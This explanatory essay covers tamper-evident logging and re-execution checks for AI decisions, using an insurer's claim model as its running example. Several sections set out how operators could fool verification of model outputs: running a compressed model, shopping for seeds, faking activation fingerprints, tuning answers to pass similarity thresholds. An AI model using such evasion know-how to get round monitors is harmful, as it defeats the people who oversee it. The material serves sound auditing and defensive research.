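An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds one level. A log of a million records therefore needs about 20 hashes per proof (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A chain of a million records would need half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

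Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* uses this structure for public logs of website certificates, the signed statements a browser uses to check that it has reached the right site. The paper works through the same seven-record tree and describes the structure as essentially the one Crosby and Wallach proposed. It also adds one prefix to a record before hashing it and a different prefix to a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

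Crosby and Wallach's tree can also be used to prove that a list is complete. In their banking example, each node stores the largest payment below it, and the hashes cover that number too. If an insurer's log stored claim amounts the same way, a regulator who asked for every claim above €5,000 could check that the branches left out contain none. The regulator would detect any logged claims the insurer omitted, but not claims that never reached the log.

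These proofs help only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach write that a log is no longer tamper-evident if its keeper knows that a particular root will never be audited. They therefore require at least one honest auditor and expect clients to immediately pass on every root they receive. Older designs often assumed that the logging machine was honest until someone broke into it, so they can help an insurer worried about hackers but not a homeowner worried about the insurer.

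### Signed receipts

The homeowner may also need to prove that a missing record should be there. In Certificate Transparency, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't provide one, that is evidence of misconduct.

This works partly because browsers can reject certificates that come without a signed timestamp, which gives companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them. Insurers face no similar pressure. If an insurer refuses a claim by phone and logs nothing, the homeowner has no receipt and the log has no visible gap. A regulator could create that pressure by ruling that a refusal without a receipt has no legal effect.

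If the insurer issued one receipt for the upload and another with the decision, an upload that never led to a decision would be easy to spot. The insurer could still run the model five times between the two receipts and log only the score it prefers, which is a problem for re-execution from the stored inputs.

A receipt is also worthless if the record behind it never reached the disk. Operating systems usually hold new data in memory for a while before storing it permanently, and a power failure during that time destroys it. An outsider then can't tell whether an insurer lost a record this way or deleted it and blamed a power failure. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a prototype that addresses this problem. The prototype checks a request to an AI system against a written policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt that states whether the record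 is safely stored. Beshane measured the overhead on an Apple M4 Pro computer.

| What happens before the caller gets an answer | Median time | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, perhaps still in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, contents on disk | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Signed record, contents and file details on disk | 16.0 ms | 244 |

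Safe storage cuts the speed by a factor of more than 100, and adding processor threads doesn't help because the system writes records one at a time. It can still handle 240 decisions a second, or more than 20 million a day, so the slowdown hardly matters to an insurer, though it would matter to a company that screens every message in a large chat service.

The prototype groups stored records into signed Merkle trees, each linked to the one before. Building a tree for 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking an inclusion proof took about 4 microseconds.

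Beshane is unusually clear about the system's limits. The system doesn't protect against an administrator who replaces the code, keys, logs and checking software together, or against someone who restores an older valid copy of the whole log. It also doesn't verify the times or model names it receives, or show that a model ran at all. Beshane reports that the software released with an earlier version of the paper could not reproduce the performance claimed there. The new measurements come from one computer and one simple policy, so the exact figures won't carry over to other machines, but the delay from waiting for a disk will probably be noticeable on most of them.

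### Outside witnesses

Receipts and proofs don't prevent equivocation, which means showing different versions of a log to different people. The insurer could keep two trees, one in which the homeowner's photograph scored 0.84 and one in which it scored 0.74. Each tree would pass every check, and the homeowner and the regulator would discover the trick only if they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap in Certificate Transparency and say that users therefore have to treat a log as a trusted third party.

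One remedy is to publish each root where everyone will see the same one, such as in a newspaper. Another is to have outsiders, called witnesses, sign it. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Users then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

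How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are M witnesses and users require N signatures, the insurer can get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least 2N − M witnesses sign both, which an honest witness won't do. With 15 witnesses, a single corrupt one could be enough if users require 8 signatures, but the insurer has to corrupt at least five if they require 10.

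The calculation assumes that the witnesses are separate. Transparency.dev reports 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, but says that the network is backed by only one team's reputation and that more independent operators would strengthen it. Software can also miscount confirmations. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking software signatures against public logs. Before version 1.2.0, a user could require confirmation from several logs, but one compromised log could satisfy the requirement because the library could count it more than once.

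Witnesses don't read the records. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checking the log's operator from checking whether the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people who do one easily forget the other. The homeowner is best placed to notice a false entry in the insurer's log, because they know what they uploaded and what answer they got. But they don't know what score the model gave, so a false score could pass every check described so far.

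### Deleted evidence in Audita

Detecting a deletion doesn't restore the record, and somebody still has to decide who was at fault. Suppose the insurer pays a false claim. The model gave it a high score and an adjuster also approved it by hand, and either alone would have triggered the payment. If the adjuster then deletes the approval, an investigator who reads only the surviving records will blame only the model.

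*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses this problem for accidents caused by teams of AI agents and robots. Each participant signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. A recorder seals the messages in Merkle trees, and the interested parties all hold the roots. If someone deletes a message, the lists and delivery receipts still point to it, so an investigator knows that it existed and who wrote it.

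Audita gives each participant a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1. In simple cases the degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this participant's action made the difference. The model and the adjuster each get 1/2, because the payment would have been stopped only if both had acted differently.

When a message is missing, Audita calculates the degree for every possibility that fits the remaining evidence and reports the range. The model's degree is 1/2 if the adjuster approved the claim and 1 if not, so its range is 1/2 to 1. The adjuster's range is 0 to 1/2. The deletion makes the answer less precise, but it doesn't shift the adjuster's share onto the model or clear the adjuster.

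Du and Chen ran 450 tests with forged messages and 450 with deleted ones. Forgeries had no effect on Audita's findings, because messages without a valid signature never enter the calculation. On a copy of the records without signatures, the forgeries caused an innocent participant to be blamed every time. After deletions, the range always included the true value, and Audita flagged every missing message and identified its author.

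These perfect scores mostly confirm that the software follows its rules, and Du and Chen say the same of the underlying result. The attacks by insiders who had valid keys and never touched the log are more interesting. An insider can choose to cause harm only if an innocent colleague has sent a particular message, which makes that message a real cause of the harm. The message became a cause in all 600 incidents they tried, but Audita still found the colleague blameless each time, because it only faults participants who have broken a duty of their own.

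The guarantees assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that participants influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita failed to attribute some of the responsibility, but it did not assign too much to anyone. All of the evidence comes from simulations and test pipelines. In an insurance office, the assumption about recorded messages would be the hardest to satisfy, because an adjuster can ask a colleague for a favour in person.

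### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Horizon is the accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and ran it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible for it. Courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

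In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, had caused some accounts to show shortfalls when no money was missing, and that the original version was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely.

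In the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. He wrote that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

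A tamper-evident log would have helped with only part of this. If subpostmasters had received a signed receipt for each day's accounts, any accounts that Fujitsu later changed would not have matched the receipt. If Fujitsu's staff had needed their own keys to enter corrections, a court could have seen who made each one. But when a bug produces a false shortfall, the entry is wrong from the start, and a tamper-evident log would have preserved the error. A prosecutor might even have cited the lack of tampering as a reason to believe the figure.

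A change in English law made the accounts harder to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament's repeal of that rule took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't.

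A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but the evidence of faults was in error logs held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, and a subpostmaster who didn't know the logs existed could hardly ask for them. The presumption was still in place in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming it. The consultation closed that April, but only a statute or a decision by a higher court can change the common law.

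A better presumption would depend on what the organisation can show. If an independent witness signed a record's root in March, a court could reasonably presume that the record hasn't changed since then. The signature wouldn't prove that the record was correct in March, and the party that ran the computer is in the best position to prove that.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants but apparently not the insurer's model for home claims. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and follow how it operates in use. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act also lists specific items to log, such as the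 start and end time of each use and the staff who verified the result.

Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or tamper-evidence, so an ordinary text file that the employer can edit could satisfy its wording. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or outputs by exploiting weaknesses. This might give a company a reason to protect its logs against hackers but, like EIOPA's similar wording, it doesn't cover tampering by the company itself. Technical standards could require more than the Act does. Beshane rightly treats Article 12 as motivation and doesn't claim that signed receipts amount to compliance.

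Both the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If a rejected job applicant complains after a year, the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

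### Personal data in a permanent log

The insurer's log would contain photographs of people's homes, their addresses and details of their finances. Copying all this into a permanent record and sending it to outsiders would protect against tampering but put those people's privacy at risk.

The usual solution is to keep the documents in an ordinary database and put only their hashes in the log. AuditWeave allows this, and *Mandato* presents it as a way to meet the EU requirement to hold no more personal data than necessary. The insurer should salt these hashes, as it would a commitment, because otherwise anyone could find a short entry, such as the invoice total, by guessing.

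Salts don't help when people need to look up entries by name. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, describes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* how he had this problem with a public log that links email addresses to encryption keys. If the log listed hashed addresses, anyone could download them and test guesses against them. He instead used a verifiable random function, which works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but that anyone can check with the public key. Guessers then have to ask his server about one address at a time, and the server can limit how often they ask.

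Even well-hidden entries can reveal patterns. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about AI decisions, warns that if the same identifier appears in several systems' logs, someone can link a person's activities across them. An insurer could avoid much of this linking by using a new random number for each claim, but that would make repeat fraud harder to spot.

### The duty to erase

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, which conflicts with an append-only log because nothing is ever removed from it. But the right has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. If the log contains only salted hashes, the insurer can also erase the photograph and the salt while leaving the hash in place. The tree still passes every check, but nobody can feasibly recover the photograph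 from what remains. Valsorda does something similar when a user asks to leave. The entries stay in the log, but his server stops providing the value needed to find them. Whether a leftover hash still counts as personal data depends on whether someone can link it to a person, so an insurer would need legal advice before relying on this.

Erasure also gives a dishonest insurer an excuse for missing evidence. If it loses the one photograph that would prove the homeowner right, the log will show that a file existed but not what was in it. Valsorda notes that no one can tell a server that loses an original from one that refuses to hand it over, so he stores the original before adding its hash to the log. The homeowner can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the photograph. If they also have the salt, they can show that the copy's hash matches the one in the log.

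Crosby and Wallach offer a way to check deletions. The insurer could attach a keep-until date to every record, and each point in the tree could store the latest date among the records below it. An auditor could then confirm that a deleted branch contained only expired records. But the date has to be right when the record is added, because changing it later would change the root. If a claim led to a dispute two years later, its record would need protecting another way, such as by a copy held by the regulator.

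### Learning the rule from the log

Cheats could also use a log to learn how the insurer decides. If it contains the model's inputs, scores and outcomes, anyone who reads enough of it can work out which stains the insurer pays for without submitting any test photographs.

This problem comes from opening the records themselves. A published root reveals nothing useful about the records under it, and inclusion proofs, which contain only hashes, don't cause the problem either if the insurer salts its records. The insurer can commit to each score separately, give the homeowner only the outcome and the hashes of their own files, and open the scores to the regulator. The regulator can then open a random sample of sealed records without copying the whole collection to another place where it might leak.

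The weakness of this arrangement is that much of the security of a public log comes from ordinary people checking their own entries. A homeowner who can't see the score has to rely on the regulator to notice that someone changed it from 0.84 to 0.74 before it was logged. An employee who can read the insurer's full log also has everything needed to coach a friend through a false claim, and even an intact tree of hashes won't show that the employee looked. The insurer therefore has to restrict who can read the log as carefully as who can write to it, and record each time someone opens a claim.

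## Reproducibility: running the decision again

A tamper-evident log can show that the insurer recorded a score of 0.74 in March and hasn't changed the entry since, but not that the model produced that score. The regulator can check this by re-execution, which means running the recorded version of the model on the recorded photograph and comparing the result with the log. If the model gives 0.84, the insurer needs to explain the difference.

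A short formula always gives the same output for the same input, but large neural networks often don't, which complicates checking a decision by running it again. The regulator has to decide how closely the two results must agree, and that choice determines which lies the check can expose.

### Four things people call reproducing a decision

Suppose the insurer also has a language model read each claim and write a one-page assessment that ends in "sudden" or "gradual". Ordinary code then approves or refuses payment based on that word. People use "reproduce" for at least four ways of checking such a decision.

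| Method | What the regulator does | Lie it can expose | Lie it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit re-execution | Runs the model again and requires an identical output | Any change of model, setting or input that alters the output | A cheaper model that happens to give the same output |
| Playback | Feeds the stored model response to the rest of the software | A decision that doesn't follow from the model's answer | An invented model answer |
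| Re-execution within a tolerance | Runs the model again and allows small numerical differences | A different model, or settings that are clearly wrong | Any deviation smaller than the tolerance |
| Agreement in meaning | Runs the model again and compares what the two texts are about | An answer to some other question | A false answer to the right question |

Unlike the other methods, playback reuses the model's logged answer instead of running the model again. Suppose the log shows that the model answered "sudden" but the insurer refused the claim. If the regulator feeds "sudden" to the payment code and the code pays, the refusal must have come from somewhere else. This check takes little computation, and variation between model runs can't affect it. But if an employee replaced the model's answer with "gradual" before the software logged it, playback will reproduce the refusal every time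 without revealing the change.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system that records what AI agents do and offers several of these methods as separate modes. Its exact mode will not start if the recorded model or software is no longer available, which is better than substituting something similar without warning. Another mode displays the record for an investigator to read, without running anything.

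Playback made no live calls to a model in any of ten test scenarios. But only two of ten workloads that used outside tools finished, because the system replayed the model's stored responses but not the tools' responses. If the insurer's software looks up plumbers in a business register, playback on this system would query the current register.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and the software picks a token at random, favouring those with high logits. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the text should be the same every time.

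Running a model again on the same input can give a different output, even at temperature zero. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one input 1,000 times at this setting on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different outputs.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for every token.

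The order changes mainly because of batching. A server processes many customers' requests together to keep its graphics processor busy, and the processor divides long sums in whichever way is fastest for the current batch size. The homeowner's assessment can therefore depend slightly on how many other people were using the server at the time. Different processors and software versions also divide the sums differently. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few parts of the network, and the other requests in a batch can affect which parts handle it.

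These differences are tiny and rarely change which token ranks highest. When they do, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests, each with 512 tokens of output, first one at a time and then in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and hardly any matched immediately after it.

If the regulator reruns the homeowner's assessment and gets a different page of text, that is weak evidence of cheating, because a single token may have changed in the second paragraph and altered the text after it.

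### What identical output costs

An operator could avoid the batching problem by processing one request at a time, but most of its hardware would sit idle. Thinking Machines Lab proposed making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach.

Gond and colleagues measured how much deterministic mode slows SGLang when it runs Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. On a large backlog of requests, SGLang produced 24–36% fewer tokens per second in this mode. The slowdown affects every request in a batch, even if only one needs a reproducible answer. With 11 requests in progress, one such request reduced the speed from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

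LLM-42 generates text at full speed and checks it afterwards. Every few dozen tokens, it runs the new tokens through the model again in blocks of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. It keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, replaces the next one with the checked version, and generates the rest again. It checks only requests for reproducible output. With one such request among 11, the system produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% below normal speed. Even when every request was for reproducible output, LLM-42 had to regenerate at most 11% of the tokens.

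Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) claim in *EigenAI* that reproducibility adds very little overhead. EigenAI is a service that lets outsiders check a model's answers by running the model again and comparing the bytes. The company that built its custom routines for multiplying matrices reports that they reach 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard ones. That figure covers only the most compute-intensive operation, so it isn't comparable with the whole-system measurements in SGLang.

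Every output hash matched in 10,000 runs on machines with the same processor, NVIDIA's H100, but none matched between an H100 and an older A100. The lack of matches overstates the difference between the two processors, because the hash covers the logits as well as the text. The logits differed by about 0.0000001, which is enough to change the hash even when every word is the same.

To get perfect matches, Alves and colleagues had to fix the processor model, the driver, the version of NVIDIA's toolkit, the packaged software and the random seed. They traced some differences to faulty memory, which they fixed by turning on error correction. A regulator who wants to check a decision from March this way therefore needs the kind of machine the cloud company used then. An insurer that handles a few thousand claims a day would have little trouble running its model a third more slowly, but keeping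 old hardware and software available for as long as homeowners can complain is probably harder.

### Token-DiFR step by step

Karvonen and colleagues designed a method called Token-DiFR for cases where the two sides can't match each other's machines exactly. It requires a copy of the model, so a regulator could use it on an openly published model, or an AI company could use it to check its own servers. An outsider can't use it on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

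Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the cloud company ran the right language model on the insurer's claims.

1. The two sides agree on a random seed, a number from which software can generate the same sequence of random-looking numbers every time.
2. At each position in the text, the cloud company's software uses the seed to draw one number for every possible token. The numbers follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution. The software multiplies each by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. It is a mathematical fact about Gumbel noise that this selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.
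3. The regulator feeds the company's finished text through its own copy of the model. One pass gives the logits for every position, typically three to five times as fast as writing the text. Because the regulator follows the company's text, a flipped token early on doesn't spoil the comparison of later ones.
4. The regulator regenerates the Gumbel numbers from the seed and works out which token it would have picked at each position. It then calculates how far the company's token fell short:

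δ = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T × g[c])

Here v is the regulator's token, c is the company's token, ℓ is the logit, g is the Gumbel number and T is the temperature. If both sides picked the same token, δ is 0.

5. The regulator caps very large values of δ so that one freak token can't dominate, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the next word is either "sudden", with a logit of 3.1 and a Gumbel number of 0.2, or "gradual", with a logit of 2.6 and a Gumbel number of 0.9. The totals are 3.3 and 3.5, so the regulator picks "gradual". If the company's text has "sudden" at that position, δ is 3.5 − 3.3 = 0.2.

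Rounding could explain such a gap only if it shifted the logits by a surprisingly large amount. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.9% of tokens from honest runs had a δ of 0.15 or less. When the provider ran a heavily compressed version of the same model, about 1% of tokens had a δ above 1.

The regulator sets the threshold from measurements, because no formula gives it. It runs the correct model on machines it trusts, collects the average scores, and picks a threshold high enough that few honest batches exceed it. These honest runs, which Karvonen and colleagues call the calibration set, can come from one reference set-up or from several that the regulator accepts. For everyday use, the researchers suggest keeping one reference set-up and making a small deliberate change to it, such as a slightly higher temperature, to decide how much variation to tolerate.

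The shared seed makes the check much harder to fool. Without a seed, the regulator could still test whether the company's tokens are about as probable, on average, as the correct model's tokens should be. But a company could run a compressed model, whose tokens look slightly too improbable, and lower the temperature until the average matches. In an experiment with this attack, the seedless test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model.

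### What Token-DiFR catches

The cheat that most concerns a customer is quantisation, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 saves memory and money but slightly changes the answers.

With the same seed, honest machines usually picked the same token more than 98% of the time, and the rate ranged from 95% to nearly 100% across all the honest set-ups. The 4-bit models still matched at 92–93% of positions, so even a 92% match rate is a sign of cheating here. The correct model with the wrong seed matched at 76–85%, because at most positions one token is so likely that the noise makes no difference.

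The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models tested. Each number measures how well the scores separate honest batches from dishonest ones, counting only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. A value of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

| What the provider did | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
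| Compressed the model to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed the model's working memory to 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Karvonen and colleagues report an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit compression within 300 tokens. That is correct, but it covers every possible threshold, including those at which many honest providers would be accused. The 0.977 in the table is more relevant to a regulator. With 1,000 tokens, the difference between the two measures hardly matters.

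The calibration set for the model in the last row included two kinds of processor, the A100 and the H200, and the honest differences between them were large enough to hide a small change in temperature. When both sides used the same H200 set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. In the mixed set-up, giving more weight to rare, large values of δ restored good results on another small fault. For the two smaller models, the choice of processor made almost no difference.

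Another honest program for running the 30-billion-parameter model disagreed with the reference so often that adding it to the calibration set made the 8-bit compression hard to detect as well. The researchers left it out of their main results because they thought such a large difference shouldn't count as noise. That choice is defensible, but it shows that catching cheating depends heavily on who picks the calibration set. If a cloud company persuades the regulator to include one unusually noisy machine, it can cheat more on all the others without being detected.

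Token-DiFR is also better for checking a provider than for checking a single decision. The researchers filled each batch with tokens drawn at random from a large collection, so their figures may overstate how informative 300 consecutive tokens from one homeowner's assessment are. If the company handled 299 claims honestly and altered the answer on one, the average would barely change. The company can also report whichever answer it likes when the totals for "sudden" and "gradual" are nearly equal, because both answers are within the tolerance, and these borderline claims are the ones people are most likely to dispute.

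At temperature zero there is no noise to share, so anyone can check a company serving an open model without the provider's help. In November 2025, the team tested five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and Silicon Flow were close to what they advertised, and the other three diverged more. At least two of those three were using an older template for formatting messages, which probably explains much of the difference. A high divergence score therefore means that a provider is running something different from the reference, which may or may not be worse. A low score doesn't prove that a provider is honest, since it could run the full model only at temperature zero, much as Volkswagen's engines ran clean only during tests.

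### Who chooses the seed

An insurer that chooses its own seeds can defeat the method. Suppose the model would answer "gradual" on 10% of seeds for a particular claim. If the insurer tries 20 seeds, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting "gradual" at least once. It can then log that run, discard the rest and refuse the claim. Token-DiFR would not detect this, because the correct model did produce the logged text from the logged seed.

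Karvonen and colleagues have the customer specify the seed, which works when the customer is checking a cloud company. It doesn't help the homeowner, whose opponent is the customer. In that dispute the seed has to come from somewhere neither side controls. For example, the rules could set

seed = H(receipt, R)

where "receipt" is the signed upload receipt and R is a random number that the regulator publishes after the upload. The insurer can't shop around for a seed, and the homeowner can't adjust the photograph to suit one.

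The insurer could still reword its instructions to the model until it gets the decision it wants. It therefore also needs to commit to the instructions, the model version and the temperature before it sees the claim.

### Activation fingerprints

Comparing tokens is a coarse check, because a compressed model usually picks the same token as the original. The network's internal values, called activations, differ even when the tokens match. A provider can record a short summary of these activations, called an activation fingerprint, and send it with the text. The verifier then runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints.

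In Activation-DiFR, the version Karvonen and colleagues propose, both sides use the same random recipe to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers while roughly preserving the distance between any two sets. They don't need to share a seed for the text. On the 30-billion-parameter model, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with a value of 0.985 on the strict measure. Token-DiFR didn't match that with 300 tokens. The fingerprints also used 25–75% less data than those of an earlier method, TOPLOC.

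But a fingerprint doesn't show that the model wrote the text. Suppose one of the insurer's employees writes a refusal, and the insurer runs it through the correct model, records the activations and submits them with the refusal. The regulator runs the same text through the same model and gets the same fingerprint. The match shows only that the insurer had access to the model and ran the text through it. Token-DiFR would probably catch this, since a person's choice of words won't follow the Gumbel noise.

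The researchers argue that fingerprints still remove the main motive for using a cheaper model, since anyone who wants to fake them has to run the expensive model anyway. That seems too optimistic, given their observation that reading a text is three to five times as fast as writing it. If a cheap model costs a quarter as much to run as the real one, and reading costs a third as much as writing, a company could write the text with the cheap model, have the real one read it to produce the fingerprints, and pay about 58% of what it would cost to use the real model throughout. Fingerprints therefore reduce the profit from cheating but don't eliminate it. Using both methods together would eliminate it, because Token-DiFR checks the choice of words and the fingerprints check the model.

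### Comparing answers by meaning

Sometimes the verifier can't use either method. An insurer might combine a commercial language model, a document search and a web service, each run by a different company that won't share seeds or weights. The wording will differ on every run, so the regulator can only check whether two answers mean the same thing.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested how well this works. The three stages of the test system were a language model (Claude Sonnet 5), a document search and a random number from a website. The questions came from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from more than one article. To compare the language model's answers by meaning, the test used a small separate model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, and took the distance between two lists as a measure of how much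 the answers differed.

To check a recorded answer, a verifier asks the model the same question k more times, measures the distance from the recorded answer to each new one, and takes the median. If the median is no higher than a fixed threshold, the recorded answer passes.

Alimoğlu asked 30 questions three times each and used 15 of them to find the best threshold, 0.608. On the other 15, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. These results are less precise than the number of pairs suggests, because all the pairs come from the same 15 questions.

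In a harder test of the threshold, the recorded answer in each of 29 trials was a confident but false answer to the question asked. Alimoğlu also tried two attackers with more sophisticated methods, who made up several false answers and submitted the one most likely to pass a particular rule. The next table gives the results with five reruns, including those for a stricter rule that sets a separate threshold for each execution.

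| Recorded answer | Trials | Rejected by fixed threshold | Rejected by per-execution threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer to a different question | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| False answer to the same question | 29 | 2 | 19 |
| False answer aimed at the fixed threshold | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| False answer aimed at the per-execution threshold | 15 | 0 | 11 |

The fixed threshold let through 27 of the 29 false answers. One of them reversed the order of two Civil War battles and got their dates wrong, but its distance from the correct answer was only 0.115 because both texts were about the same two battles.

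Running the model more often didn't catch more false answers. With one rerun, 26 of the 29 false answers passed, and with five, 27 did. The false answers typically lay about 0.24 from the reruns, which is below the threshold of 0.608, so measuring that distance more precisely with extra reruns wouldn't make them fail. Extra reruns could help only against a false answer whose typical distance is above the threshold but which sometimes passes by luck.

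The fixed threshold is so loose because it has to suit every question, including those on which honest answers vary a lot. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 from the reruns. The per-execution rule instead works out from the reruns themselves how much honest answers to this particular question vary. Five reruns can be paired in ten ways. If μ is the average distance within those ten pairs and σ is the standard deviation, the recorded answer passes only if

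median distance to the reruns ≤ μ + σ

For example, if the pairs are 0.08 apart on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, the threshold for that question is 0.11, and a false answer at 0.24 fails.

This rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers instead of 2. Part of the improvement comes from being stricter, so Alimoğlu looked for the lowest fixed threshold that would still have accepted every honest answer. In hindsight, that threshold was 0.437, and it would have caught 9 false answers. The other ten or so catches seem to come from fitting the threshold to the question.

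The number of reruns does matter for the new rule, because the rule estimates the variation from them. Three reruns give only three pairs, and the rule rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. With four reruns it rejected 2, and with five it rejected none. But zero out of 15 is compatible with a true false rejection rate as high as 18%, far too high for accusing anyone of fraud.

The attacker who targeted the per-execution rule asked the model the same question five times, estimated the threshold from the answers and submitted the most promising of four falsehoods. The rule still caught 11 of 15 submissions, partly because the verifier draws its reruns only after the attacker has committed to an answer, so the attacker can't know the exact threshold. An attacker who skipped the questions that looked hopeless would have done better, with 6 of 10 submissions caught.

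All this comes from one author, one small test system and at most 29 trials of any kind. Nobody has used the per-execution rule in a working system. The gap between 2 and 19 is unlikely to be luck, but the exact detection rates could easily be quite different elsewhere. The protocol also assumes that the operator chose the distance measure and threshold before seeing its own answer, but doesn't enforce this.

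Alimoğlu reports a mistake to watch for. In an early run, the program picked up settings from a configuration file on the computer it was running on, and two honest answers to the same question came out 0.95 apart. With the fixed threshold, that difference would have made an honest operator look like a cheat.

Distance in meaning is a poor test in the homeowner's case. Two assessments of the same ceiling that differ only in their verdict, "sudden" or "gradual", will be close together, as the two accounts of the battles were. The regulator should compare the verdicts separately and use the distance only to spot assessments of some other claim.

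### A forgery that reproduces perfectly

Suppose the model is deterministic, the regulator has the same hardware as the cloud company, the seed came from outside, and the log is intact. The regulator reruns the decision on the homeowner's €4,200 claim 1,000 times and gets the same approval each time, down to the last bit.

The plumber's invoice was for €1,200, and the homeowner had changed the figure before uploading it.

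Every run read the same altered invoice, so every run approved it. They would have approved a genuine invoice for €4,200 just as reliably, so rerunning the decision can't show whether this one is forged. If the regulator thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of forgery, it should still think so after a thousand matching runs. Reruns can't expose a bad rule either, because the model that gave a genuine photograph of a burst-pipe stain 0.74 will give it 0.74 every time.

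The regulator still learns from the reruns that the cloud company ran the right model and the insurer applied its stated rule, so if the payment was wrong, the fault lies in the evidence or in the rule. Once someone has found the forgery, the regulator can also run the same software with the real figure to see what would have happened. Here the insurer would still have paid, since €1,200 is also under the €5,000 limit, but it would have paid €3,000 less.

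If the software looked up the plumber again during a rerun to catch a forgery, it could get a different answer for innocent reasons, such as the plumber having retired in May. To keep the decision reproducible, the insurer would have to store the register's answer from March and use it in every rerun. Alimoğlu's test system stores and reuses its random number in the same way, and the study notes that such a rerun checks only consistency with the stored value, not whether the outside event took place. If the homeowner had invented the plumber and got a false entry into the register, every rerun would use that entry.

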